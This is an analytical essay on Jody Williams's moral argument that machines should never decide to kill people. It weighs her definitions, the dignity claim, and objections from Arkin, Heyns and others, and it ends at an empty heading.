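# Jody Williams's moral argument that machines must never decide to kill humans

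## Jody Williams and what she means by a killer robot

Jody Williams, born in Vermont in 1950, is an American peace activist who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Since 2011 she has also argued for a ban on weapons that find and kill people without a human making the decision. Campaigners call them "killer robots", though diplomats prefer "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Some of her reasons concern the weapons' probable effects, but her central reason is moral. She thinks it is wrong to let a machine decide to end a human life, because a machine is not a moral being.

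### From landmines to killer robots

Williams spent the 1980s on projects connected with the wars in Nicaragua and El Salvador. Then the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and the German relief group Medico International asked whether she could build a coalition to press governments to ban antipersonnel mines, she recalled in IPS's *World Moving Towards a “Devastating Marriage” of Artificial Intelligence & Weapons* (2021). The coalition began with those two groups and a staff of one. She described how it grew in Democracy Now!'s *Nobel Peace Prize Laureate Launches Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, an April 2015 interview. She first approached organisations that already dealt with mines, such as Human Rights Watch, which had written reports on the casualties, and Handicap International, which worked with amputees. The campaign then found a core group of governments that also wanted a ban.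 Activists laid a simulated minefield in front of the negotiating room so that diplomats had to walk through it.

The campaign started in October 1992, and by September 1997 it had a treaty banning the use, production, trade and stockpiling of antipersonnel landmines. That December, 122 states signed it. Talks had begun under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its members act by consensus, so one state can block all the others. Governments that supported a ban left those talks and negotiated the treaty among themselves. The CCW now hosts the talks on killer robots.

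Nongovernmental organisations agreed to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012. On 20 November, in Democracy Now!'s *Killer Robots* (2012), Williams and Steve Goose, the director of Human Rights Watch's arms division, urged a ban. In the transcript in Truthout's *Killer Robots*, she describes a steering committee that was still being formed. The campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013, with a "friendly" robot in front of Parliament. Williams is one of its founders, and the Nobel Women's Initiative, a group of women peace laureates that she chairs, has presented her as the campaign's spokeswoman. The coalition had 54 member organisations at an early count and 130 in 60 countries by October 2019, according to Lederer of the Associated Press. States took up the subject in the CCW in 2014. They were still negotiating in Geneva in November 2026, with the United States,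 Russia and Israel resisting binding rules, according to Foulkes's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

### The legal vocabulary

Much of the debate uses the terms of international humanitarian law (IHL), the laws of war, which limit whom and what armies may attack and how. Two of its rules come up constantly, and Williams explains both in *PART II* of an article for the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects such as hospitals and schools. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the civilian harm attackers expect is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. For example, if a commander could destroy a truckload of ammunition only by shelling the crowded market around it, the attack would very probably be illegal even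 though the truck is a military objective.

A camera image cannot settle a judgment of that second kind. Goose made much the same point in 2012, when he doubted that a machine programmed in advance could weigh military advantage against harm to civilians on a changing battlefield. Williams is more categorical, telling an interviewer in 2016 of her "firm belief" that autonomous weapons "cannot possibly comply with the laws of war".

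"Meaningful human control" is the standard that many states and campaigners want to write into law. It means enough human understanding and judgment over each use of force for the decision to be a person's own. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control over individual attacks. Williams's own definition is plainer.

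### Her working definition

In 2012 Williams said a killer robot would kill "with no human in the loop", meaning that no person would have to approve each attack before the weapon fired. She described the drone, which a human being has to fire at the target, as a precursor. People who hear "killer robot" tend to think of drones, and Williams has had to correct them repeatedly in interviews.

At The Hague in 2015, Williams illustrated the difference between a remotely operated drone and a killer robot by using her interviewer, Amy Goodman, as an example victim. In the first case, somebody on a drone base looks at a screen, judges that Goodman is an enemy and pushes the buttons that release the missiles. In the second, a drone's program lets it take off, fly around, choose the whole room as a target and blow it up "all by itself". The aircraft and the explosion could be identical, but in the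 second case no person looks at the target and decides to attack.

Her shortest definition of a killer robot comes from Mitra (2016), *'Machines can't make life & death decisions'*, an interview for the Indian news site Firstpost: "When you take a human being out of the drone—that's the difference". She called this a working definition and acknowledged its complexities. Some governments had been telling the CCW for three years that the subject was too complex to define. Williams thought they were stalling and pointed out that negotiators never finish defining a weapon until the end of the negotiations. That seems a fair point about diplomacy, but it helps her moral argument less, since anyone who holds that a kind of act is wrong in itself needs to explain, at least roughly, which acts count.

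Williams distinguishes drones from killer robots, but she does not approve of drones. *Borderless Battlefield* (Williams, 2011), her earliest text on the subject, is mostly an attack on the American drone programmes. Yet even in that paper she demanded only disclosure, public debate and respect for existing law for drones, while writing that fully autonomous weapons "should be banned outright".

In 2015, Goodman asked Williams who would control a swarm of robot planes. Williams answered that a commander would decide to use the swarm and push the buttons to release it, but agreed that nobody would control it once it was flying. She therefore requires a person to decide on each specific attack and its target. Launching a weapon or switching it on is not enough, because a person does that with every weapon.

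Applied that strictly, the test almost covers landmines, the weapon she became famous for opposing. "You plant them in the ground, you walk away," she said of them in the same interview, and no human then decides on the particular death. The usual definition of a fully autonomous weapon excludes mines because it covers only a weapon that "selects" its targets, and a mine goes off under whoever steps on it. Still, the similarity suggests that her two campaigns share more than their methods.

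The test is also lax about how much control the human must have. If an operator has two seconds to click "approve" on a target that software has proposed, a human has still pushed the button, so on Williams's account the weapon is not a killer robot. It is doubtful that the operator has decided anything, and the stricter phrase "meaningful human control" exists to rule out such cases. Williams (2015), in *Killer robots are not “inevitable”*, noted that states had repeatedly affirmed the need for such control, then played on the phrase by urging the CCW to exert "meaningful human control" over killer robots. But in that essay she was reporting a standard that others had voiced. In the interviews where she defines the weapon herself, she asks only whether a person decides to fire.

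### Borderline systems

Williams's definition of a killer robot depends on autonomy in killing, not in steering. She noted in 2011 that drones were increasingly carrying out preprogrammed missions, and in 2016 she said that this changes nothing as long as somebody is watching the computer and deciding to push the button.

Missile defences are a much harder case. Williams told Mitra that some countries deny that autonomous weapons exist because they do not want a treaty to cover defensive systems they already own, which she described as autonomous. Speaking for the campaign, she said the sole purpose of these systems was to stop a barrage of incoming missiles when "there is no way a human being can respond". By her own test, then, these weapons fire without anyone deciding on each shot.

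Williams could exempt missile defence systems from the ban on two grounds. The first is their target. She habitually speaks of weapons that "target and kill human beings", and an interceptor aimed at a missile does not do that. The second is necessity, since no person could act in time. This ground is risky for her argument because the commander of a robot swarm could also claim that speed excuses the absence of a human decision. Her own comment on missile defence, "One could argue about that too", commits her to neither ground. The first fits the rest of her writing better, and it makes a human target part of the definition of a killer robot.

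That reading doesn't settle the case of the South Korean border sentry, which would be shooting at people. Williams described it in 2016 as a machine that sits facing the demilitarised zone, would shoot if something came into view, and could become autonomous at the flick of a switch. If so, the same gun is a killer robot on one setting and an ordinary remote weapon on the other, and her definition applies to how a machine is used. This is awkward because she wants a treaty to ban production and trade as well, and an inspector looking at the hardware may not be able to tell which kind of weapon it is. She and her colleagues call systems on the cusp "precursors". Goose, commenting in 2012 on a Samsung sentry system, said it was not yet fully autonomous because a human could still override it, though he thought it unlikely that anyone would. This is his view, not hers, and it concerns looser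 control than a human in the loop, because the machine acts unless somebody stops it.

Because many weapons are close to becoming killer robots, accounts differ on whether any exist yet. Stop Killer Robots (2015) posted a statement dated 20 October, apparently Williams's address to a United Nations audience, that includes the sentence "No military has yet fielded such weapons". Six months later she told Mitra that they were "essentially real". She may have meant only that the precursors needed very little more work to become killer robots.

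Williams sometimes stretches the term. At The Hague she went straight from the self-directed drone to "those weapons" being used for crowd control, giving the example of a spider-like flying drone with tear gas. In an op-ed for Vice, she raised a North Dakota law that let police put tasers, tear gas and rubber bullets on drones. Neither example fits her definition of a killer robot, because the weapons are "less than lethal" and she does not claim that they choose their own targets. The examples serve better as warnings about where military technology ends up.

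Mitra also asked her directly whether using LAWS for defence would be legitimate. "It would depend," Williams said. "How could one predict it now?" She added that things supposedly developed for defence too often end up being used for offence. Her answer is surprising, because if it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill a person, a defensive purpose should not make it acceptable. Perhaps she still had missile interceptors in mind, having discussed them a few minutes before, in which case her answer is consistent with her position. But her worry about defensive weapons turning offensive is about consequences, and it leaves open what she would say about a sentry gun used only for defence. The reply was offhand and comes from this interview alone, so it is weak evidence either way.

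### Where she has made the case

Williams has set out her views mostly in short pieces, for audiences that range from intelligence ethicists to television viewers.

| Date | Text | Occasion and audience |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2011 | Williams, *Borderless Battlefield* | Article in the *International Journal of Intelligence Ethics*, before the campaign existed |
| 20 November 2012 | Interview, transcript in Truthout | American news audience, the day after Human Rights Watch released its first report on killer robots |
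| 15 April 2015 | Williams, Geneva essay | Delegates and campaigners at the second CCW meeting on the subject |
| April 2015 | Interview, Democracy Now! | Centenary gathering of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, The Hague |
| 20 October 2015 | Statement, Stop Killer Robots | United Nations audience |
| 2015 | Williams, Vice op-ed | General readers, in a series on technology and "forever war" |
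| 18 April 2016 | Interview, Mitra | Indian news readers, on the third CCW meeting |
| October 2019 | News conference, reported by Lederer | Journalists at the United Nations |
| 2019 or later | Georgetown article, *PART II* | Readers of a university journal of international affairs |
| March 2021 | Faces of Peace interview, excerpts in IPS | General readers |
| July 2026 | Panel on the moral challenges of AI and war | Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican |

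Some of these dates are inferred. The Georgetown article is undated but cites events of 2019. The October 2015 statement shares several sentences with the Vice op-ed almost word for word, which is good evidence that Williams wrote both. Common Dreams (2021) dates the original Faces of Peace interview to March, a month before the excerpts appeared.

The Vatican panel was part of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, which met from 14 to 16 July 2026 in the grounds of Castel Gandolfo. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) describes the assembly's purpose as addressing the dangers that AI and nuclear weapons create together. Williams took part alongside the ambassador Alexander Kmentt, Gary Marcus, Emelia Probasco and the international relations scholar Toni Erskine, according to ANU's *Professor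 Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* (2026).

Over a dozen laureates signed the assembly's final document, the Rome Declaration, at the Capitol in Rome on 16 July, according to Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* reports that more than 200 participants affirmed it. The text, Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), is collective and should not be read as Williams's own words. Its signatories want a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development, the elimination of nuclear weapons, and a guarantee that an automated system never makes the final decision to launch one. They also want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, and Clarke (2026) led her report, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, with that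 demand. The declaration makes meaningful human control the standard for nuclear launch systems. It contains no general ban on autonomous weapons, and the treaty it proposes would not cover a border sentry that shot people on its own.

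## The moral line and human dignity

At the United Nations in October 2019, Williams told reporters that killer robots "are crossing a moral and ethical Rubicon", meaning a point of no return. Her reason, as Military Times reported, was that a "machine is not a moral anything". She called it "grossly unethical and immoral" to let machines use algorithms to decide what to attack. She added that machines should serve human beings, a concern she had already raised with Democracy Now! in 2012.

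In her April 2015 essay for the Geneva talks, Williams had expressed the same conviction as an appeal: "We must not cede the power of life and death". A year later she told Mitra that the morality of letting machines make such decisions was "beyond my comprehension". That remark expresses horror without giving a reason for it. She comes closer to an argument in the Georgetown article, where she writes that machine killings violate "the right to life and the concept of human dignity" and that machines "are not inherently moral beings". Her explicit claim about dignity appears only in that passage, and she does not define the word.

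### A shared vocabulary

Others besides Williams have used the image of a moral line. In May 2014 Human Rights Watch (2014) told the CCW that fully autonomous weapons would cross "a fundamental moral and ethical line" by "ceding" decisions about life and death, eleven months before Williams used the same verb. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, wrote in 2018 of "a moral line that should never be crossed", and Human Rights Watch (2024) called it "an unacceptable moral line". Heyns (2013), then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had used similar terms before any of them, writing in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that robots "should not have the power of life and death over human beings". Pope Leo XIV wrote in his first encyclical that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force, according to Human Rights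 Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026).

Williams also signed a collective version of the argument. On 12 May 2014, the day before the first CCW talks on the subject, fourteen individual Nobel peace laureates and six laureate organisations issued a joint statement, which she delivered at the meeting. The signatories included Desmond Tutu, F. W. de Klerk and Amnesty International. The full text appears in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Nobel Peace Laureates Call For Preemptive Ban on “Killer Robots”* (2014). Its main moral claim is that it is "unconscionable" that human beings are expanding research on machines able to kill people without human intervention.

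The laureates give no reason for that judgment. Most of their statement concerns other matters, such as the laws of war, accountability and a new arms race. It also lists supporters' arguments that the weapons spare soldiers' lives, do not tire or panic, and cost less. Because several people signed the statement, it is evidence of what Williams would endorse, but not of how she would argue. Still, de Klerk had been a head of state with an army at his command, so the signatories' shared objection was presumably to machines deciding to kill, not to all killing in war.

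### The argument, premise by premise

Williams does not set out her reasoning in steps, but her remarks fit this argument:

1. Deciding to kill a person is a moral act, and only a being able to grasp the value of a life may perform it.
2. Machines are not such beings.
3. A fully autonomous weapon makes that decision.
4. So using one is wrong, however accurate it is.

Williams says explicitly that machines are not moral beings. She also uses the word "decide" herself to describe what the weapon does. In a 2014 press release from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, she warned of a future in which "compassionless robots decide who to kill". She states the conclusion as well, except for its last clause.

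Williams leaves the premise about who may decide unstated. She comes closest to it in the Georgetown article, where she says that empathy and compassion are "essential for complicated and ethical decision-making in war". This could mean that a being without those traits has no right to make the decision, or only that it will decide badly. Her June 2014 article for *Foreign Policy* is closer to the second reading. In the text reprinted in Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014), she says the weapons would eliminate human judgment and compassion, "endangering civilians".

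The objection that machines decide badly is contingent, because better machines could overcome it, whereas an in-principle objection would hold however accurate the machines became. *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross draws the same distinction and concedes that objections based on the limits of technology are contingent. Williams's talk of a Rubicon makes sense only as an in-principle objection, since deploying a technology too early would not cross a line of that kind.

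The argument also lacks a premise. If a machine is not a moral being of any kind, it cannot do wrong, any more than a falling rock can. To show that somebody acts wrongly, the argument must add that people do wrong when they hand the decision to kill to a machine. Williams plainly believes this. She speaks of "ceding" the power and "allowing" machines to decide, which are both things people do.

Williams's colleagues are more explicit about accuracy. Heyns supposed for the sake of argument that robots could obey the laws of war and would save lives on average, then asked whether it was still "inherently wrong" to let them decide whom to kill. If it was, he wrote, no other consideration could justify using them, "no matter the level of technical competence at which they operate". He answered that machines should not have life-and-death powers over humans, though he recommended national moratoria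 and not yet a permanent ban. Wareham wrote that no technological improvement could solve the problem and that any killing by such a weapon is "arguably inherently wrong", a claim Williams makes without the "arguably".

### What the dignity claim is

In this debate, "dignity" has a fairly exact sense. In a 2018 report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, Human Rights Watch separated respect for life from respect for dignity. To respect life, an army must keep killings few and avoid unjustified ones. Respect for dignity concerns the process behind a killing, and requires whoever takes a life to first understand its value and what its loss means. A machine that kills by algorithm understands neither, so it reduces its target to an object. The report quotes Heyns, who told CCW delegates that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

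The claim is that a killing violates the victim's dignity if nobody able to understand the worth of that life has considered whether to take it. The standard is undemanding. Every human life deserves "as a minimum some deliberation", Heyns said in UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. But it protects enemy soldiers as well as civilians and does not depend on how many people die, so even a lawful, perfectly aimed shot at a single combatant would be wrong without that deliberation.

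The philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar position in 2012 on legal grounds. As Heyns summarises him, the laws of war implicitly require a human decision to use lethal force. Without one the killing is arbitrary, and the right to life forbids arbitrary killing. On this account, a machine that shoots a combatant violates his right to life, even if a soldier could lawfully have shot him, because no person judged the case. This helps Williams, who mentions the right to life alongside dignity. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, a review of the debate, the Sheffield computer scientist Sharkey (2018) writes that justice, for Asaro, requires a person to consider the evidence, weigh other interpretations and reach an informed opinion.

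### Does the machine decide?

A commander who launches a killer robot has certainly made a decision. Perhaps it is the only decision, and the weapon carries it out as a shell carries out a gunner's. An opponent of the weapons makes this argument in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) published without endorsing. The essay suggests that a commander who knows a system's limits could take a calculated risk that it will misread a situation. Commanders take much the same risk when they send soldiers, who also misread situations.

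*Robots and Respect* (Sparrow, 2016) describes definitions of "autonomous" ranging from a weapon capable of some significant operation without direct human oversight to a moral agent with free will. Williams's argument fails as worded at either end of this range. If killer robots decide only in the minimal sense, it's doubtful that they perform a moral act at all. If they decide in the strongest sense, they are moral agents, and Williams is wrong about machines.

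The argument can be repaired by basing it on what people do instead of what happens inside the machine. When a swarm of weapons selects its own targets, nobody decides that a particular person should die. Under the revised argument, every killing requires such a decision from somebody capable of making it, and a person who uses a killer robot ensures that nobody makes it. This fits Williams's own test, which is whether a human being decided on the specific attack, and it doesn't depend on a theory of machine minds.

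The repaired argument also applies to some weapons that have a human operator. Emelia Probasco, a former servicemember, warned on the Vatican panel that a human in the loop is not automatically a failsafe. In her remarks, published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, she argued that meaningful control takes training, regular exercises and serious oversight, and that a state unwilling to pay for them "has already delegated the decision to the machine".

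### Who may decide to kill

Sharkey doubts that a machine could ever qualify to make this decision, because it would need empathic concern for people and a real understanding of how they behave. In a more recent text, Human Rights Watch gives a blunter reason, that machines "are not living beings". Heyns wrote that they "lack morality and mortality". These last two claims seem meant to rule out future machines as well as present ones, but they leave open why only mortals should have the standing to decide, since an immortal being could presumably understand that a death is a terrible thing.

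If Williams objects only because machines cannot understand the value of a life, she must accept that her objection would not apply to a machine that truly could. This concedes less than it seems to, because making a weapon better at hitting the right people does not bring it closer to understanding why their lives matter.

Human soldiers are a bigger problem for her argument, since many have killed without thinking about the value of the life they took. In a 2015 paper on acting for the right reasons, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser imagined such a soldier, a racist who enlists in a just war to kill people he hates but obeys every rule. They argued that something is morally wrong with his killings, even though a decent soldier might have fired the same shots. They argued that a machine's killings are morally defective too, because it cannot act for the right reasons either.

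The example supports the idea that a killer's reasons matter. A defender of the weapons can reply that the relevant reasons are the commander's, just as they are the shooter's when someone fires a gun. And even if the racist's motives make his actions worse, that may not settle who should fight. Most people would rather keep him out of the army, but few would replace him with a decent man whose poor aim would kill many more civilians.

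### Artillery and landmines

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom Sharkey lists among the critics of the dignity claim, has argued that it makes no difference to victims whether a crewed aircraft or a robot bombed them. Artillery raises the same doubt, because a gunner firing at a map reference ten miles away knows nothing about the people he may kill. Probasco made a related point in response to the pope's warning that AI reduces victims to data, saying that armies had done that without AI. Sharkey sees strong reasons for a ban and thinks that autonomous weapons offend dignity in several ways. But she concludes that they are "not unique in this respect" and advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone.

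One could reply by condemning some of the other weapons as well, as Heyns did with landmines. He argued that machines should not hold life-and-death powers over humans, and added that this was "among the reasons landmines were banned". This reply would suit Williams because her test for a killer robot already almost covers mines.

But she has also attacked mines simply for the harm they do. "All they do is mutilate or kill your own people," she said in Nobel Women's Initiative's *Nobel Laureates Back the Ban on Antipersonnel Landmines* (2025), when Finland, Poland and the Baltic states were moving to leave the treaty. That argument would not apply to an imaginary mine that killed only invading soldiers, though her claim about dignity still would.

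Artillery is a harder case for the dignity claim, because few people who want to ban killer robots also want to ban howitzers. A defender of the claim can say that the artillery officer could have thought about the people in the field and held fire, but so could a commander who releases a robot over the same field for ten minutes. Both attacks meet a requirement to consider the victims as a group, and neither meets a requirement to consider each victim individually.

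The remaining difference is how much the person leaves undecided. The artillery officer knows where and when the attack will happen, while the commander of a swarm that hunts across a province for days knows neither and has little idea who will be there. This difference is morally important, but it is one of degree, and it counts against long, wide-ranging missions far more than against short, confined ones. The ICRAC essayist grants that where any line is drawn may be somewhat arbitrary, but still wants a bright one because an arms race would push states further once they crossed it. That is a sensible reason for a rule, but it appeals to consequences.

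Some writers apply the dignity argument to the side that kills. According to Sharkey, Heyns later argued that people lose dignity when machines kill in their name, because they lose the chance to make a moral decision. *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) likewise describes autonomous violence as dehumanising those who dispense it as well as those who suffer it. Birnbacher's point about the victims does not apply to this version of the argument. But it differs from the claim in Williams's Georgetown article, where the violated right is the victim's right to life.

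### Two strikes on the same target

The in-principle objection can lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose a commander must destroy a target and can send either an autonomous weapon or a human crew. Both strikes are lawful, achieve the same military result and kill 20 enemy fighters. Of the 100 civilians nearby, the autonomous weapon will kill 5 and the crew will kill 10.

If using the machine is wrong no matter how accurate it is, the commander must send the crew, and five more civilians will die so that a person makes the decision. Williams does not discuss such a choice in the Georgetown article or with Mitra, but her 2019 statement that these weapons "should not be allowed to exist" suggests she would give the same answer.

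A more moderate objector could say that the indignity counts heavily but can be outweighed. Let *w* be the badness of the indignity in one machine killing, measured in civilian deaths. The fighters die in either strike, so their deaths cancel out, but only the machine's strike subjects them to the indignity. The machine's strike then scores 5 + 25*w* against the crew's 10, and it is worse only if *w* is greater than 0.2. If the machine improved until it killed no civilians, its strike would score 20*w*, and *w* would have to exceed 0.5 for it to be worse than the crew's. Nobody can measure *w*, but on the moderate view better accuracy makes the machine easier to justify, so a ban that holds "however accurate it is" no longer follows automatically.

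The civilians' preferences are also a problem for the objector. None of them knows who will be hit, and each faces a 10% chance of death from the crew but only 5% from the machine, so they would presumably all choose the machine. The ICRAC essayist proposes a human right "not to be killed on the decision of machines". People can usually waive a right when insisting on it would endanger them, so the objector has to say that this one cannot be waived.

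The best defence of the absolute view is that other moral rules are absolute too. Many people think an army may not torture a prisoner even to save five lives. But nearly everybody can see the wrong done to a torture victim, whereas Birnbacher disputes the wrong of dying by a machine's choice.

In practice a commander might have a better option, such as letting a human operator use the machine's sensors. This would often be the right policy, but it may not always be possible. The ICRAC essayist points out that communication links fail and that very small robots may lack the bandwidth for remote control. The essayist opposes autonomous weapons but concedes that a robot able to recognise armed people could well spare more bystanders than a 500-pound bomb dropped on the roof.

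### What better technology could answer

Williams's other objections depend on the machine's abilities. In the Georgetown article she argues that machines would struggle to react to unexpected changes in battle and could therefore break the laws of war. Sharkey's review gives examples of decisions that would be difficult for a machine, such as recognising that insurgents are burying their dead, or that children have been forced to carry rifles, and holding fire as a person can. According to the review, software might choose the munition that would kill the fewest children near a school, but it could not judge whether to attack there at all.

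These difficulties are serious, but they don't prove Williams's view that compliance is impossible in every setting. Heyns thought the answer was "probably less absolute". He wrote that a weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, while one that had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

Williams makes a similar argument about bias. She writes that human beings, not a neutral "superior intellect," will program the weapons, that no human being is free of bias, and that facial recognition already has problems of this kind. All of that is true, but soldiers are biased too. The objection therefore depends on whether the machine would be more biased than the people it would replace, and engineers could make the machine less biased.

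According to Williams, the United States, Israel, South Korea, Russia and China argue that technology will advance far enough to make the objections obsolete. She calls their arguments "diversionary". The appeal to progress does miss the point of her objection in principle. Better sensors and fairer training data might reduce mistakes about who is a civilian, but a person still would not decide on each death. The appeal is relevant to her claims about distinction, proportionality and bias, but promised improvements do not justify deploying a weapon that cannot yet comply.

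Williams needs the objection that machines should not kill on principle if she wants a permanent ban. The ICRAC essayist observes that if the main concern were weapons' limited ability to tell combatants from civilians, the appropriate response would be regulation and slow deployment until the technology was good enough.

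## Compassion, distance and the ease of going to war

Williams also objects to killer robots because she believes they would dehumanise war, and her writings give three reasons. A soldier sometimes holds fire out of compassion, which a robot cannot feel. People find it easier to kill from far away, and a weapon that needs no operator puts the greatest possible distance between killer and victim. A government that risks none of its own soldiers will go to war more readily. These are claims about cause and effect, so they depend on evidence in a way that her moral rule against machines deciding to kill humans does not.

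### Compassion as a restraint

Williams told Democracy Now! in 2012 that soldiers often "factor in other circumstances" when deciding whether to kill, and that robots would be very unlikely to do so because they lack compassion and empathy. She gave no example, but American drone crews have described some. For *Distance in War*, Campo (2015), a US Air Force officer, interviewed more than a hundred people who had killed from Predator and Reaper drones. Twenty-two recalled being ordered to strike when something "did not feel right". They delayed, looked harder and argued for another course, and all believed that obeying immediately would almost certainly have harmed civilians or caused other unintended damage.

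These are people's own accounts of their good judgment, and nobody can check what would have happened otherwise. Unease about a target isn't quite compassion, and a machine programmed to be cautious might also have waited. Still, the accounts show what a person can do between receiving an order and firing.

Compassion can also lead soldiers to spare people whom the law allows them to kill. Suppose a soldier finds an enemy fighter washing in a river, his rifle on the bank. IHL generally allows the soldier to shoot, but he may let the man live because he sees someone much like himself. A robot that followed IHL perfectly could still fire. Programmers could tell it to spare bathers, but they would have to think of each such case in advance, and armies have little reason to ask them to.

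### Soldiers without anger

In a Democracy Now! clip, Tom Standage, digital editor of *The Economist*, raised the main objection to Williams's argument. He said that if engineers could build robot soldiers, they could program them not to rape or burn down villages, and the robots would feel no anger or excitement in combat. People might therefore want to leave decisions about killing to machines.

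In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the Georgia Tech roboticist Arkin makes a fuller version of this argument. He expects robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. It could combine information from many sensors faster than a person. It also need not have the human habit of twisting new information to fit expectations, which he thinks contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

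For evidence of how soldiers behave, Arkin uses a mental health survey that the US Army conducted in Iraq in 2006. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, and the rate was nearly twice as high among those with high levels of anger. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Arkin also gives these figures:

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
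|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do | 28% | 31% |

The figures are bad, but "mistreating" meant stealing, needlessly damaging property, or hitting or kicking someone, and did not include killing (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that troops with hostile attitudes had not acted on them, and credited good leadership and training. Her claim was too generous, since a tenth of those surveyed had admitted to some mistreatment.

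She may have been right about training, though. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) studied an American brigade in Iraq whose officers showed their troops clips from films such as *Platoon* and led discussions about them, in a session of 60 to 90 minutes. Reports of needless damage to property fell from 13.6% before the training to 5.0% afterwards, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained comparison group, so something else may have contributed. But if so little training can help that much, Arkin's robot has to outperform soldiers who behave better than those in his survey.

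Arkin is more pessimistic. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls being human "the weakest point in the kill chain". Even so, he supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and wants robots used only in narrow situations, alongside soldiers.

Williams answered Standage by citing the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who thinks the idea that robotic weapons could make these decisions is ridiculous. That reply rejects Standage's premise, and better engineering could prove it wrong. Her point about compassion is better, because a robot without rage would also lack pity. But she does not show that pity saves more people than rage kills. Arkin's survey doesn't settle this, because it counts abuses, and nobody counts the shots that soldiers decide not to fire. Arkin cites the closest thing to such a count, a claim that only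 15% of 400 American soldiers interviewed in the Second World War had fired at the enemy in an engagement. Historians have disputed that figure, and fear may explain some of the reluctance.

According to Human Rights Watch, Sharkey and his colleagues also reply that autonomous weapons would be more likely to carry out unlawful orders if programmed to, because they have no emotions. This is a serious problem for Arkin, because his own list of reasons why armies kill civilians includes punishing a population and gaining a strategic advantage, as well as revenge and recklessness. He says such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence, but a robot would not need to think that way if its commander did. A general who wants a village burnt needs soldiers willing to burn it, and some may refuse. Engineers could build a robot that refuses too, but the same army could reprogram it. Robots would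 probably commit fewer crimes out of anger but be more reliable tools for crimes that a government has planned.

### Killing at a distance

In her 2011 article Williams drew largely on other writers to argue that physical and emotional distance from a victim make killing and atrocities easier. She took the basic idea from Dave Grossman, a retired army officer who wrote *On Killing*. She quoted P. W. Singer, an authority on robotic warfare, on how easily drone operators forget that "they were not gods from afar". She also quoted Philip Alston and Hina Shamsi, who warned of a "PlayStation mentality" among young operators raised on video games. The two asked whether killing would become more attractive than capture, and whether commanders would accept more civilian deaths.

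Williams herself added that killing somebody by computer from thousands of miles away is about as disconnected from battlefield killing as a person can get, and that fully autonomous weapons would be even more disconnected. She supported the second claim only with two defence contractors' description of a robot army that has no feelings about the enemy.

Recent experiments give Grossman's idea some support. Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, asked students to test a machine that supposedly crushed ladybugs. The students had to kill at least two and could kill up to ten. Some sat beside the machine, and others operated it from another room over a video link. No insects actually died. Among the 205 students who believed the story, the remote group felt less bad about the task, averaging 5.06 on a nine-point scale of negative feeling,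 compared with 5.91 for the group beside the machine. The remote group also chose to kill slightly more insects, but that difference could easily have been chance. An earlier experiment with the same set-up had found more killing at a distance but no significant difference in feeling. Both results are consistent with Grossman's idea, though killing ladybugs is very different from killing people.

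Nearly three-quarters of the drone crew members Campo interviewed reported an emotional response to their first kill, and every one of them rejected the comparison with video games. One man said he couldn't get the image of the body out of his mind, began to think about the dead man's child, and broke down about two weeks later. Campo could say that distance had not removed these reactions, but not whether it had weakened them, because he had no comparable figures for other combatants.

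The camera may be one reason. Crews sometimes watch a person for weeks or months, the psychiatry researcher Seth Norrholm said in Air Force Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). They see their target play football and eat with others, and may then be ordered to kill him the next day. *The Distance Paradox*, a British study of Reaper crews, describes how physical and psychological distance grew together over the history of weapons, and considers how the drone's close view may make its targets seem human again. A drone crew 7,000 miles away watches its victims die, while a gunner may never see his. Williams's argument treats the drone as extremely distant in both of Grossman's senses, but it may be distant only physically.

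### Two pictures of the drone operator

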